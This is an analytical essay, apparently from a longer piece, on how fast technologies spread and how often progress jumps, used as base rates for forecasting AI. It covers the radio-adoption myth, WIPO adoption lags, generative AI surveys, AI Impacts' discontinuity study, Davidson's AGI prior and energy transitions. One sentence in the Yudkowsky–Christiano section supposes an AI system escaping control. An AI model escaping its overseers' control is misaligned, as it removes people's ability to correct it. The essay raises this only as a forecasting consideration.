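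People also chose ChatGPT as an example because it spread so fast. The UBS analysts wrote that in 20 years of following the internet they could not recall a consumer app growing faster. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) gives their comparison times of nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. ChatGPT was therefore the fastest of many thousands of apps, so it is a poor guide to how fast a typical app spreads.

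### Radio's 38 years

In the late 1990s people began making a comparison like Tang's, with the internet in place of ChatGPT. They said that radio had taken 38 years to reach 50 million users and television 13, while the internet had needed only four. The Norwegian researcher Gisle Hannemyr started collecting examples in January 2001 and soon had several hundred. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) reports that people credited the figures to more than a dozen individuals, including Bill Gates. Some writers said the figures described the United States, while others applied them to Asia or the whole world.

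The earliest source Hannemyr found was a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. It showed radio starting in 1922 and growing in a nearly straight line to about 50 million American users in 1960, which is where the 38 years come from. Hannemyr calculated that if the graph were right, only 28% of Americans would have used radio in 1960 and only 25% television. Every other source he had contradicted this. He asked the report's two authors about their data, but they did not reply.

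In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce turned the graph into the sentence that was then widely repeated. It moved the internet's starting date from 1994 to 1993, when the Mosaic web browser came out, and cut the time to four years. Its notes show that it also counted internet users worldwide, although Morgan Stanley's radio and television figures covered only the United States. Newspapers reported the numbers within days. A report for the European Commission copied them without credit that October, and a witness later submitted them to a committee of the British House of Commons.

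Hannemyr then counted the American users of each technology again, mostly from census surveys. He multiplied the number of households that had the technology by the average household size, and counted years from when the technology opened to the public in roughly its modern form. The last column below shows his ten-year figures as a share of the American population at the time.

| Technology | Counted from | Users after 5 years | Users after 10 years | Share of Americans after 10 years |
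|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 0.6 million | 0.9 million | under 2% |
| Radio | 1920 | 17 million | 56 million | about 46% |
| Television | 1945 | 16 million | 80 million | about 48% |
| Internet | 1989 | 6 million | 79 million | about 28% |

Radio, television and the internet each reached 50 million users within ten years, while the telephone took about 43. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio or television.

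His method probably overstates how quickly the internet spread, because it counts everyone in a connected household as a user, and a family was more likely to share a radio than a computer. The internet also had a head start. It had about 400,000 American users in 1989, and in 1994 and 1995 it absorbed older online services such as CompuServe and America Online, which together had about 8 million subscribers.

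The choice of starting dates is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks the internet began with Mosaic would get four or five years from Hannemyr's own figures, close to the Department of Commerce's answer. But anyone who moves the internet's starting date should use an equivalent date for radio. Counting from the first demonstrations, in 1894 for radio and 1969 for the internet's predecessor, gives about 35 years for radio and 28 for the internet. By that measure the internet spread somewhat faster, but nowhere near ten times faster.

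Hannemyr's correction did not spread as well as the error. In *Has the Internet Become Indispensable?*, Hoffman, Novak and Venkatesh (2004) cited him as demonstrating that the internet's adoption had outpaced earlier media "by several magnitudes". That phrase comes from the opening of his abstract, where he describes the popular belief he goes on to reject. On his website, Hannemyr wonders whether they read any further. He also notes that the misleading statistics later resurfaced in a report by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford.

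Investors acted on the same belief. In the spring of 1999, more than two dozen venture capitalists competed to fund seven websites for pet owners. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, blamed much of the dot-com bubble on belief in "Internet time", the idea that consumers now took up new products in a fraction of the time they used to. In *The myth of Internet time*, he counted only one strikingly new product that the public had adopted so fast, the web browser. CDs and mobile phones had each taken over a decade, and after six years Amazon still sold less than 10% of American books. His rule was that even a compelling product needs about ten years to become widespread.

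### Three generations of mobile network

WIPO's evidence for a speed-up is much better than Morgan Stanley's graph. Fink and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of each country's adoption lag against the year of invention. For technologies invented before 1990, the lag falls by 0.92% with each later year of invention, so it halves about every 75 years. For those invented after 1990, it falls by 5.7% a year and halves about every 12 years.

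The later group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, with 90 observations, only 12 of them from advanced economies. Fink and colleagues therefore advise caution about the advanced economies, but the larger problem is that three technologies, all successive versions of one service, are very few for a trend. Their average lags were 8, 7 and 2 years. The average barely changed between 2G and 3G, so nearly all the acceleration comes from 4G, whose short lag is one of the least exact in the study. If 4G had taken 4 years instead of 2, the average annual decline in the lag from 2G to 4G would be 3.9% instead of 7.7%.

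Right truncation, the absence from a dataset of recent cases that would take longer than the time observed, could also make newer technologies seem to spread faster than they do. 4G dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country in the study could have a 4G lag longer than 14 years. The limit is 22 years for 3G and 32 for 2G.

The effect can be large. If countries always adopted new inventions at a steady rate over 40 years, researchers whose data end in 2023 would see lags of up to 32 years for an invention from 1991, with an average of 16. For an invention from 2009, they would see lags of up to only 14 years, with an average of 7. They would conclude that lags were shrinking by about 4.6% a year, close to WIPO's 5.7%, even though adoption had not sped up.

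The mobile figures do not look like this example, and 4G really did spread quickly. If truncation were hiding many slow countries, the slowest ones we can see should have lags close to the limit. But 99% of the 4G lags were 4 years or less, against a limit of 14, and 99% of the 3G lags were 12 or less, against a limit of 22. Some slow countries may be among those without usable data, but WIPO's separate coverage figures also show 4G levelling off worldwide as it nears saturation.

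Truncation is more serious for the choice of technologies. Fink and colleagues included only technologies already in wide use, so the most recent ones on their list must have spread quickly. An invention from 2009 that needs 40 years to spread would not qualify yet, and solar power would not have qualified in 1968, 14 years after Bell Laboratories made its silicon cell. WIPO's chart of these lags has only one entry invented after 4G, generative AI.

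Fink and colleagues do not discuss right truncation. WIPO handles it properly elsewhere in the same report, in a chart of how soon inventors abroad cite a new patent. WIPO gives every patent the same five-year window and leaves out the most recent years because their citations are still incomplete.

We can do something similar with the adoption lags by asking what share of countries had each technology within 14 years of its invention, the longest anyone could have observed 4G. The shares below come from the percentiles that Fink and colleagues published, and cover only the countries whose estimates passed their tests.

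| Technology | Invented | Countries that had it within 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1876 | between 10% and 50% |
| Electricity | 1882 | under 10% |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | between 10% and 50% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | about half |
| Electric cars | 1973 | almost none |
| Wind power | 1978 | between 10% and 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | nearly all |
| 3G networks | 2001 | nearly all |

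Digital technologies still show acceleration under this test, but electric cars and wind power do not. The test cannot correct for slow recent inventions that are missing from the list.

The size of the acceleration is also unclear from the paper. Its abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the only two in its table are 3G, at 7 years, and 4G, at 2. The average for everything invented from 1950 onwards is about 16.5 years, so the abstract may name the wrong period. In *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a post about the research, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) write that each generation of technology spreads "exponentially faster than the previous one". Their table contradicts this, since electric cars date from the same year as personal computers but took 23 years longer to spread.

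A study of American homes by Christophe Van den Bulte, summarised by WIPO, gives better evidence of a general speed-up. He followed 31 electrical products introduced between 1923 and 1996, from early appliances to personal computers. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to spread from a few homes to nearly all of them. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. He traced the change to rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in where and how people lived, and products that could use existing networks such as television broadcasts. These causes can weaken, so forecasters can't assume that the speed-up will continue.

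### How many people use generative AI, and how much

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in all, about one person in seven. The best detailed figures are American. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, describes a survey by a trade association of technology companies. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports a study of employees that involved the polling firm Gallup.

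| Measure, United States, 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | Wham |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use it | 60.8% | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for work | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Adults who use it every day | 30% | Wham |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 5.3% | Harvard University |
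| Share of all work hours saved by using it | 2.1% | Harvard University |

The 75% and the 2.1% do not conflict, because the 75% is the share of people who use the technology at all, while the 2.1% depends on how intensively they use it and how much time it saves. Someone could still quote the 75% to argue that AI has already taken over the economy, or the 2.1% to argue that it has barely started. If workers who use AI have typical hours, the 5.3% corresponds to about 13% of their working time, or five hours in a 40-hour week.

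Dividing 2.1 by 5.3 suggests that an hour of work with AI saves about 24 minutes. This estimate comes from a survey about time and does not measure output. If workers spent all the saved time on more of the same work, output per hour would rise by about 2%, but some presumably finish early or spend the time on something less useful.

Use at work has not grown steadily either. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the tracker's figure for workers as 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. By August it was back to 40.5%, and the share of work hours had fallen from 6.3% in May to 5.3%. Surveys vary by chance and August is a holiday month, so this is not good evidence of a decline, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the rise between November and May.

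Much of the growth in ChatGPT's traffic has come from more households using it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses records of households' web browsing to measure this growth. ChatGPT sessions per household, including households that did not use it, tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The published breakdown implies that 2.3 times as many households were using it, while the average user household used it only about 30% more often.

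Use is also uneven among people who do the same job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about their occupations and tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". They found that workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half have adopted it. Jobs where AI cannot help are therefore only part of the reason for uneven use, since many people who could use it for the same work do not.

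Even so, the reach of generative AI is very hard to reconcile with Odlyzko's ten-year rule. About 60% of working-age Americans were using it less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The tracker also compares generative AI with the personal computer. This comparison is much fairer than Tang's because it measures use at work for both. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took.

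### Using what is already there

The main reason to expect this speed to last is that software can run on equipment people already own. A telegraph company had to string wires to each town before anyone there could send a message, but people could use ChatGPT for free on their own phones and computers. WIPO says generative AI spread rapidly mainly because the equipment was already in place, whereas electric cars need charging stations.

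The same mechanism explains other records. In July 2023 Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, and 100 million people signed up in five days, far faster than ChatGPT reached that number. Anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps, so Threads could draw on an audience that Instagram had built over more than a decade.

The fast spread of one technology can therefore depend on the earlier, slower spread of another, and places the earlier technology has not reached have to wait for it. According to WIPO, only 12% of Africans had access to a 5G network in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans, and many low-income countries are still at an early stage with generative AI, partly because of limited internet access. Inventions that cannot use an existing network remain slow to develop or spread, even in rich countries. A genetically modified crop takes about 16.5 years on average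 to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach 1% of their market.

How quickly a more powerful AI system would spread depends partly on which earlier technologies it resembled. One that worked through a web browser could reach 100 million people in about two months, as ChatGPT did. One that needed robots, or a regulator's approval for each use, would probably spread much more slowly, as electric cars and genetically modified crops have.

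Intensity is harder to predict, and the surveys usually used to measure it may soon stop working. They ask people how many hours they spend using AI, which made sense when a person had to type every question. If a company sets an AI agent to work overnight on a task that used to take an employee a week, the employee may report only the few minutes spent giving instructions. Intensity could then rise quickly while the share of work hours stayed near 5%, and a forecaster who watched only that share would miss the increase.

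## How often does progress come suddenly?

To judge how suddenly someone might invent a technology, and not just how fast it will spread, a forecaster needs to know how often technologies have jumped ahead of their past progress. The fullest count is in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace led at the research group AI Impacts. She and her colleagues, who last updated it substantially in 2020, looked for discontinuities, single advances that put a measure of progress many years ahead of its earlier trend.

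### Progress measured in years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ones and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They looked for historical data on the promising suggestions and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

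They measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then, and is now 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the advance is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The result depends on which trend the researchers extend. They normally assumed growth by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. On that assumption, the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in 1858. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, along a curve that would have reached arbitrarily large sizes by the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

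Because some trends were unclear, the researchers called a discontinuity robust only if they judged that it clearly broke with an established pattern. Ten events, including the Great Eastern, produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
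| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
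| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### How a plane gained 351 years

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record-holding ocean liner. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in the speed of Atlantic crossings, although aeroplanes did not suddenly become faster in 1919.

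The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for the next sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic speed record, because they couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. When they finally could, the record jumped to reflect all those years of improvement.

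Someone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could therefore have predicted this jump. The jump in speed from ballistic missiles was also predictable, because a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Once rockets were improving faster than planes, the first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

### Nuclear weapons by the kilogram and by the dollar

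Over the roughly thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, and other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000.

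The jump disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar instead of by weight. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if development costs are spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of a bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war, and about a tenth as much by 1950.

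One possible explanation, suggested by AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives*, is that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. The wider results fit this idea. Sixteen of the 38 trends concerned a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting all jumps of ten years or more. The six trends closest to what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had two in total, both shorter than a century. But six trends are very few, and it is not obvious that cost was the measure that mattered in 1945, because low weight allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

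People who compare AI to nuclear energy may have a different jump in mind. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison concerns a single nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as its builders add the last of the material it needs. The 7,000-year figure measures how much explosives improved from one design to the next. Someone who thinks an AI system could rapidly improve itself needs evidence about the pile, which the history of explosives does not supply.

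### From ten events to a rate

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity, meaning one equal to a century or more of progress. Averaged across trends, these occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year, which implies about a 2% chance that a given trend will have one in the next twenty years. They are so large that they still account for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. The 0.1% rate is the better starting point for forecasting whether a jump will come in the next few years, while the 14% is more relevant to how much of a trend's long-run progress will come in jumps.

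The rate depends on how we average. AI Impacts gets about 0.02% a year when it pools every year of every trend. This figure is low because a few trends include thousands of ancient years with poor data.

The researchers describe the 32% as something like an upper bound for technology in general, because they sought out abrupt trends. The other rates are biased upward for the same reason. A smaller error lowers the rates, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

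The search still found more jumps than Grace had expected. AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate "extremely low" and said the group had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 the group had found fifteen events that produced robust jumps.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by listing 50 technologies without regard to how abruptly they had developed, including condoms, candles and roller coasters. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big discontinuity. He made these judgements much more quickly than AI Impacts made its own, and some looked wrong when checked more closely. For example, he thought the invention of a new type of transistor in 1959 was probably a discontinuity, but a reader pointed to data showing that the growth of computing power per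 dollar hardly changed at the time.

Even if Sempere's figure is right, it is the chance of a big jump at any point in a technology's history. A jump in AI could have come in any of many years, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be lower, unless something about that level makes a jump more likely.

### What happens around a jump

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the study, later looked for patterns in how major advances come about. He found that the first version is usually too poor to be of much practical use. Inventors reach a milestone first by sacrificing everything it does not require. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A letter sent by ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

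Engineers ordinarily build a device with no practical use first, to check the principle. Korzekwa thought the clearest exception was the atomic bomb. The materials were so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the Manhattan Project solved many practical problems before testing anything.

He also found that progress often speeds up after a breakthrough. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known temperature at which a material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If this pattern is real, a jump matters mainly because more fast progress is likely to follow. However, Korzekwa took most of his examples from technologies that people had already suggested as cases of abrupt progress, and he had not checked rigorously whether the patterns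 held elsewhere.

### AI's own record

The study included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet contest, while every rival mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend by error rate, four by the logarithm of the error rate, and six by the reciprocal of the error rate. All three figures are based on only two earlier years of the contest.

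AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses a Swedish association's ratings of each year's best chess program from 1984 to 2018. It finds steady improvement apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years' worth of progress. That year the association began testing some programs on faster computers, and a strong new program appeared.

This is weaker evidence for smooth progress in AI than it looks. The study measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so a fast-moving field needs a much larger improvement to register the same jump. Explosives had improved so slowly before 1945 that doubling their power would have counted as a jump of several centuries. A measure of AI that doubles every year would have to jump a thousandfold to be ten years ahead, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ to be a century ahead. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without producing what the study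 calls a large discontinuity.

More recent data look less smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though Epoch could not determine the exact rate. Grace and Korzekwa saw the same combination of a jump and faster progress in older technologies.

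### Yudkowsky and Christiano choose their measures

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected powerful AI to arrive through steady improvement. One of their disagreements was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Christiano first measured the progress of Go programs in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By this measure, he estimated that AlphaGo's stronger successor was about five or six years ahead of the trend, after allowing for its extra computing power. Yudkowsky suspected somebody had picked the measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable, and said the obvious choice was Elo, a rating based on game results.

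Christiano then recalculated. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the new one was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it represented 16 years of progress in about five and was 11 years ahead. After further adjustments he settled on roughly ten, and agreed that this was a lot more than five. The same program could therefore fall on either side of the study's ten-year threshold.

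They also disagreed about which measures matter. Christiano argued that technologies improve gradually on the measures people care about, and that jumps become rarer as more money goes into a field. He asked Yudkowsky for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of the kind of leap Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could find some graph that made even the atomic bomb look like part of a steady trend, for instance by dividing the destruction it caused by the cost of the whole industry. He expected world economic output to stay on trend until AI was powerful enough to bypass the rest of the economy. He said that a driverless car that can handle 99% of road situations has almost no economic value.

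That example works like the aeroplane's range. If a system needs to cross some threshold before anyone can use it, its usefulness will jump even if its underlying abilities improve smoothly. Christiano would reply that companies look for uses for half-finished systems, as they have with language models that make mistakes. A forecast of AI's economic effects should probably rely more on his measures, because many people are working to improve them. Yudkowsky's point is stronger if the danger is a system that escapes control, because that depends on whether it can do a few particular things, and nobody is trying to make those abilities grow gradually.

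Later in the discussion Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using base rates for AI at all. He said that in 1800 a list of earlier boats and buildings would have been almost useless for predicting the power of a bomb based on unknown physics. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought such a list was a reasonable place to start. If one technology in twenty had made an extreme jump, he would give the next one about a 5% chance of doing so, and change that estimate a lot if he learned that it used new physics. He did not think AGI was that different from existing AI. Both could start from 5% and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how unusual it is.

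### A forecast from years of failure

The AI Impacts study is about how abruptly a measure rises, not when anyone will reach a goal. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed timing in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little more than when people had started trying to build it and that they had not yet succeeded.

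His method needs an estimate of the chance of success in the first year, *f*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (n + 1/f)

If *f* is ½, this becomes 1/(n + 2), the eighteenth-century rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year that anyone tried to build it, which is absurd, so Davidson wanted a much smaller *f*.

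He counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance for the next year was 1/(64 + 300), or about 0.27%. To find the chance of success within 16 years, by 2036, we multiply together the chances of failing in each of them:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%, which agrees with the roughly 4% in Davidson's report. Other assumptions about the chance of success in the first year give very different answers.

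| First-year chance | Success within the first 50 years | Success within 16 years, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 1.5% |

Past years of failure lower the chance of success surprisingly little. At 1/300, a field that had just started would have a 5.1% chance of success within 16 years, against 4.2% for one that had failed for 64 years. By this reckoning, the long wait for AGI is only weak evidence that the next 16 years will also end in failure, though people who say it has been ten years away for their whole lives are right to discount the forecasts they heard.

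The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson based on several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He preferred values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 near the middle. He also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of calendar years, which raised the estimates because both had been growing fast. His overall central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%.

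Critics can fairly object to these reference classes. A list of ambitious but feasible technologies leaves out goals that proved infeasible, which is survivorship bias again. Inventions that transformed society are so few that adding or removing one would change the estimate. The method also assumes that AGI could have arrived in any year since 1956. If AGI required several breakthroughs in sequence, success in the early decades was practically impossible, and we learned almost nothing from the failures of that period.

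The most serious objection is that the formula doesn't account for how close anyone has come to building AGI. For a forecaster who thinks AGI does not yet exist, six more years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/364 in 2020 to 1/370 in 2026, even though in those years AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to completing programming tasks that take a skilled worker a day. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to revise with such evidence, and it is misleading only if they don't revise it.

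### When the conjectures start to fall

Davidson liked famous mathematical conjectures as a reference class partly because they have clear start and end dates. When a conjecture is stated, nobody knows how hard it will be to settle. Judging by past conjectures, about half remain open after a century, which implies a 0.7% chance of a solution each year.

In 2026, AI helped to settle several open problems in quick succession. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) examines a counterexample, found with an Anthropic model, to an algebraic conjecture from 1939. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how AI overturned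 a central assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

These four are also hand-picked successes, so how surprising they are depends on how many open problems they were picked from. If each problem has a 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of four or more solutions in one year is only about 1 in 180 for a pool of 100 equally famous problems, but about 1 in 6 for a pool of 300. There is no agreed list of famous problems, and P versus NP, perhaps the best known in computer science, is still open.

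The count is therefore less informative than how the solutions were found. The 0.7% rate comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. The tools have since changed, so the rate is probably now too low for any problem that AI can attempt.

Conjectures were useful because they were a separate record of how long hard intellectual goals take. If they are now being solved faster because of AI, a higher conjecture rate would reflect AI's own progress, not independent evidence from another field, so it would not justify using Davidson's formula to get an earlier date for AGI. That progress is good evidence about AGI, but a forecaster should weigh it directly, by asking what the systems that solved these problems still cannot do.

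## What happened when energy researchers argued from fast cases?

In 2016, energy researchers had a similar dispute over how quickly the world could replace fossil fuels. One researcher collected examples of fast transitions, and specialists in how technologies spread criticized his collection. Ten years later, we can compare what people expected then with what has happened to solar power and electric cars.

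### Smil's fifty years

The best-known advocate of the slow view is Vaclav Smil, an energy historian at the University of Manitoba. He summarised it in a 2014 Scientific American article, *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*. Smil starts counting when a fuel supplies 5% of the world's energy. Coal reached 5% around 1840, 25% in 1875 and 50% in 1900. Oil took 40 years to go from 5% to 25%, and natural gas took 55. He concluded that each change of dominant fuel takes 50 to 60 years and saw "no technical or financial reason" to expect renewable energy to rise faster.

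His main reasons were scale and sunk costs. In 2012 the world used 20 times as much fossil energy as in the 1890s, when coal was overtaking wood, so a new energy source has far more to replace. The mines, pipelines, refineries and filling stations were worth at least $20 trillion, and owners are reluctant to close a coal plant built to run for 30 years.

Smil could also point to optimistic forecasts that had failed. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, said that small renewable sources would supply a third of America's energy by 2000. In 2011 all renewables supplied less than 10%, mostly from old sources such as dams and wood. Al Gore said in 2008 that the United States could replace its whole electricity supply within a decade, but it did not.

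Smil admitted that three fuels are a small sample, but he did not pick them for being slow. His list leaves out hydroelectric and nuclear power, which were slower still, because neither has ever supplied a quarter of the world's energy.

### Sovacool's ten cases

In *How long will it take?* (2016), Benjamin Sovacool, a professor of energy policy, contrasted this mainstream view with evidence that some transitions had been much quicker. He described ten of them in a June 2016 working paper, *The history and politics of energy transitions*, measuring speed by the number of years a fuel or technology took to go from 1% to 25% of its market.

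| Place | What people switched to | Years from 1% to 25% | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol | 1 | 2 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 | 0.28 |
| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 3 | 216 |
| Denmark | Plants producing both heat and power | 3 | 5.1 |
| Sweden | Efficient electronics for office lighting | 7 | 2.3 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 | 592 |
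| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 | 11.5 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 | 72.8 |
| Ontario | Away from coal power (25% to zero) | 11 | 13 |
| United States | Air conditioning | 16 | 52.8 |

Sovacool says these transitions affected almost a billion people, but more than 80% of them were in the two stove programmes. The Indonesian government gave households a free stove, a gas cylinder and the first fill, and cut the subsidy on the kerosene they had been using.

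France is a more impressive example, because power stations are expensive and slow to build. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, the government decided to generate all the country's electricity from nuclear reactors, and France built 56 of them between 1974 and 1989. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 4% in 1970 to almost 40% in 1982.

Sovacool thought both sides were partly right, and that a transition's apparent speed often depended on what people counted and when they started. American air conditioning took 16 years counting from 1947, when cheap window units went on sale, but 61 years counting from Willis Carrier's first modern system in 1902. He gave four possible durations for Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars: one year, more than twenty, almost thirty and more than eighty. He argued that future transitions could go faster because people had learned from earlier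 ones, but he did not conclude that the next one would be fast.

A paper from the British policy institute Chatham House draws a stronger conclusion from his work. It quotes his statement that the historical record seems to support the mainstream view. But it also quotes his statement that *some* transitions can happen much faster than people believe, and uses this to support its own thesis that the current transition *will*. Toby Ord warns about the same step from "can" to "will" in AI forecasting.

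### Did the threshold halve his figures?

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied the same year in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*. They said that energy historians usually measure the time until a technology reaches 50% of its market, and that Sovacool had halved his durations by stopping at 25%.

This criticism is too strong by the three critics' own standard. They assume that technologies spread along a logistic curve, as hybrid corn did, so ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the market share, rises at a constant rate. That quantity is −4.6 at a share of 1%, −1.1 at 25% and 0 at 50%. Going from 1% to 25% therefore covers 3.5 of the 4.6 units between 1% and 50%, and takes about three-quarters of the time. Stopping at 25% would halve the duration only if the share grew in a straight line.

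Dutch gas fits the logistic version better. Gas took 10 years to go from 1% to 25% of Dutch energy. Doubling that time would give 20 years from 1% to 50%, and the logistic curve would give 13. Gas took 12 years to go from under 2% in 1959 to 50% in 1971.

Grubler and colleagues doubled the durations of Sovacool's transitions and got 6 to 32 years, leaving out Brazil and Kuwait. The logistic conversion gives 4 to 21 years. Both ranges are far shorter than the comparable 47 to 69 years for western European countries' energy systems in the twentieth century. Sovacool's 25% threshold also had a precedent, because Smil uses the same milestone in his own work.

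### Sales and fleets

The critics had a stronger case about Brazil. Flex-fuel cars made up 17% of new cars sold there in 2004 and 90% in 2009, but only 40% of all registered cars by 2010. Annual sales (a flow) can change quickly, but the total number of registered cars (a stock) changes slowly because most people keep the car they have. When the United States required catalytic converters, nearly every new car had one within a year, but they took 10 years to reach 80% of cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%.

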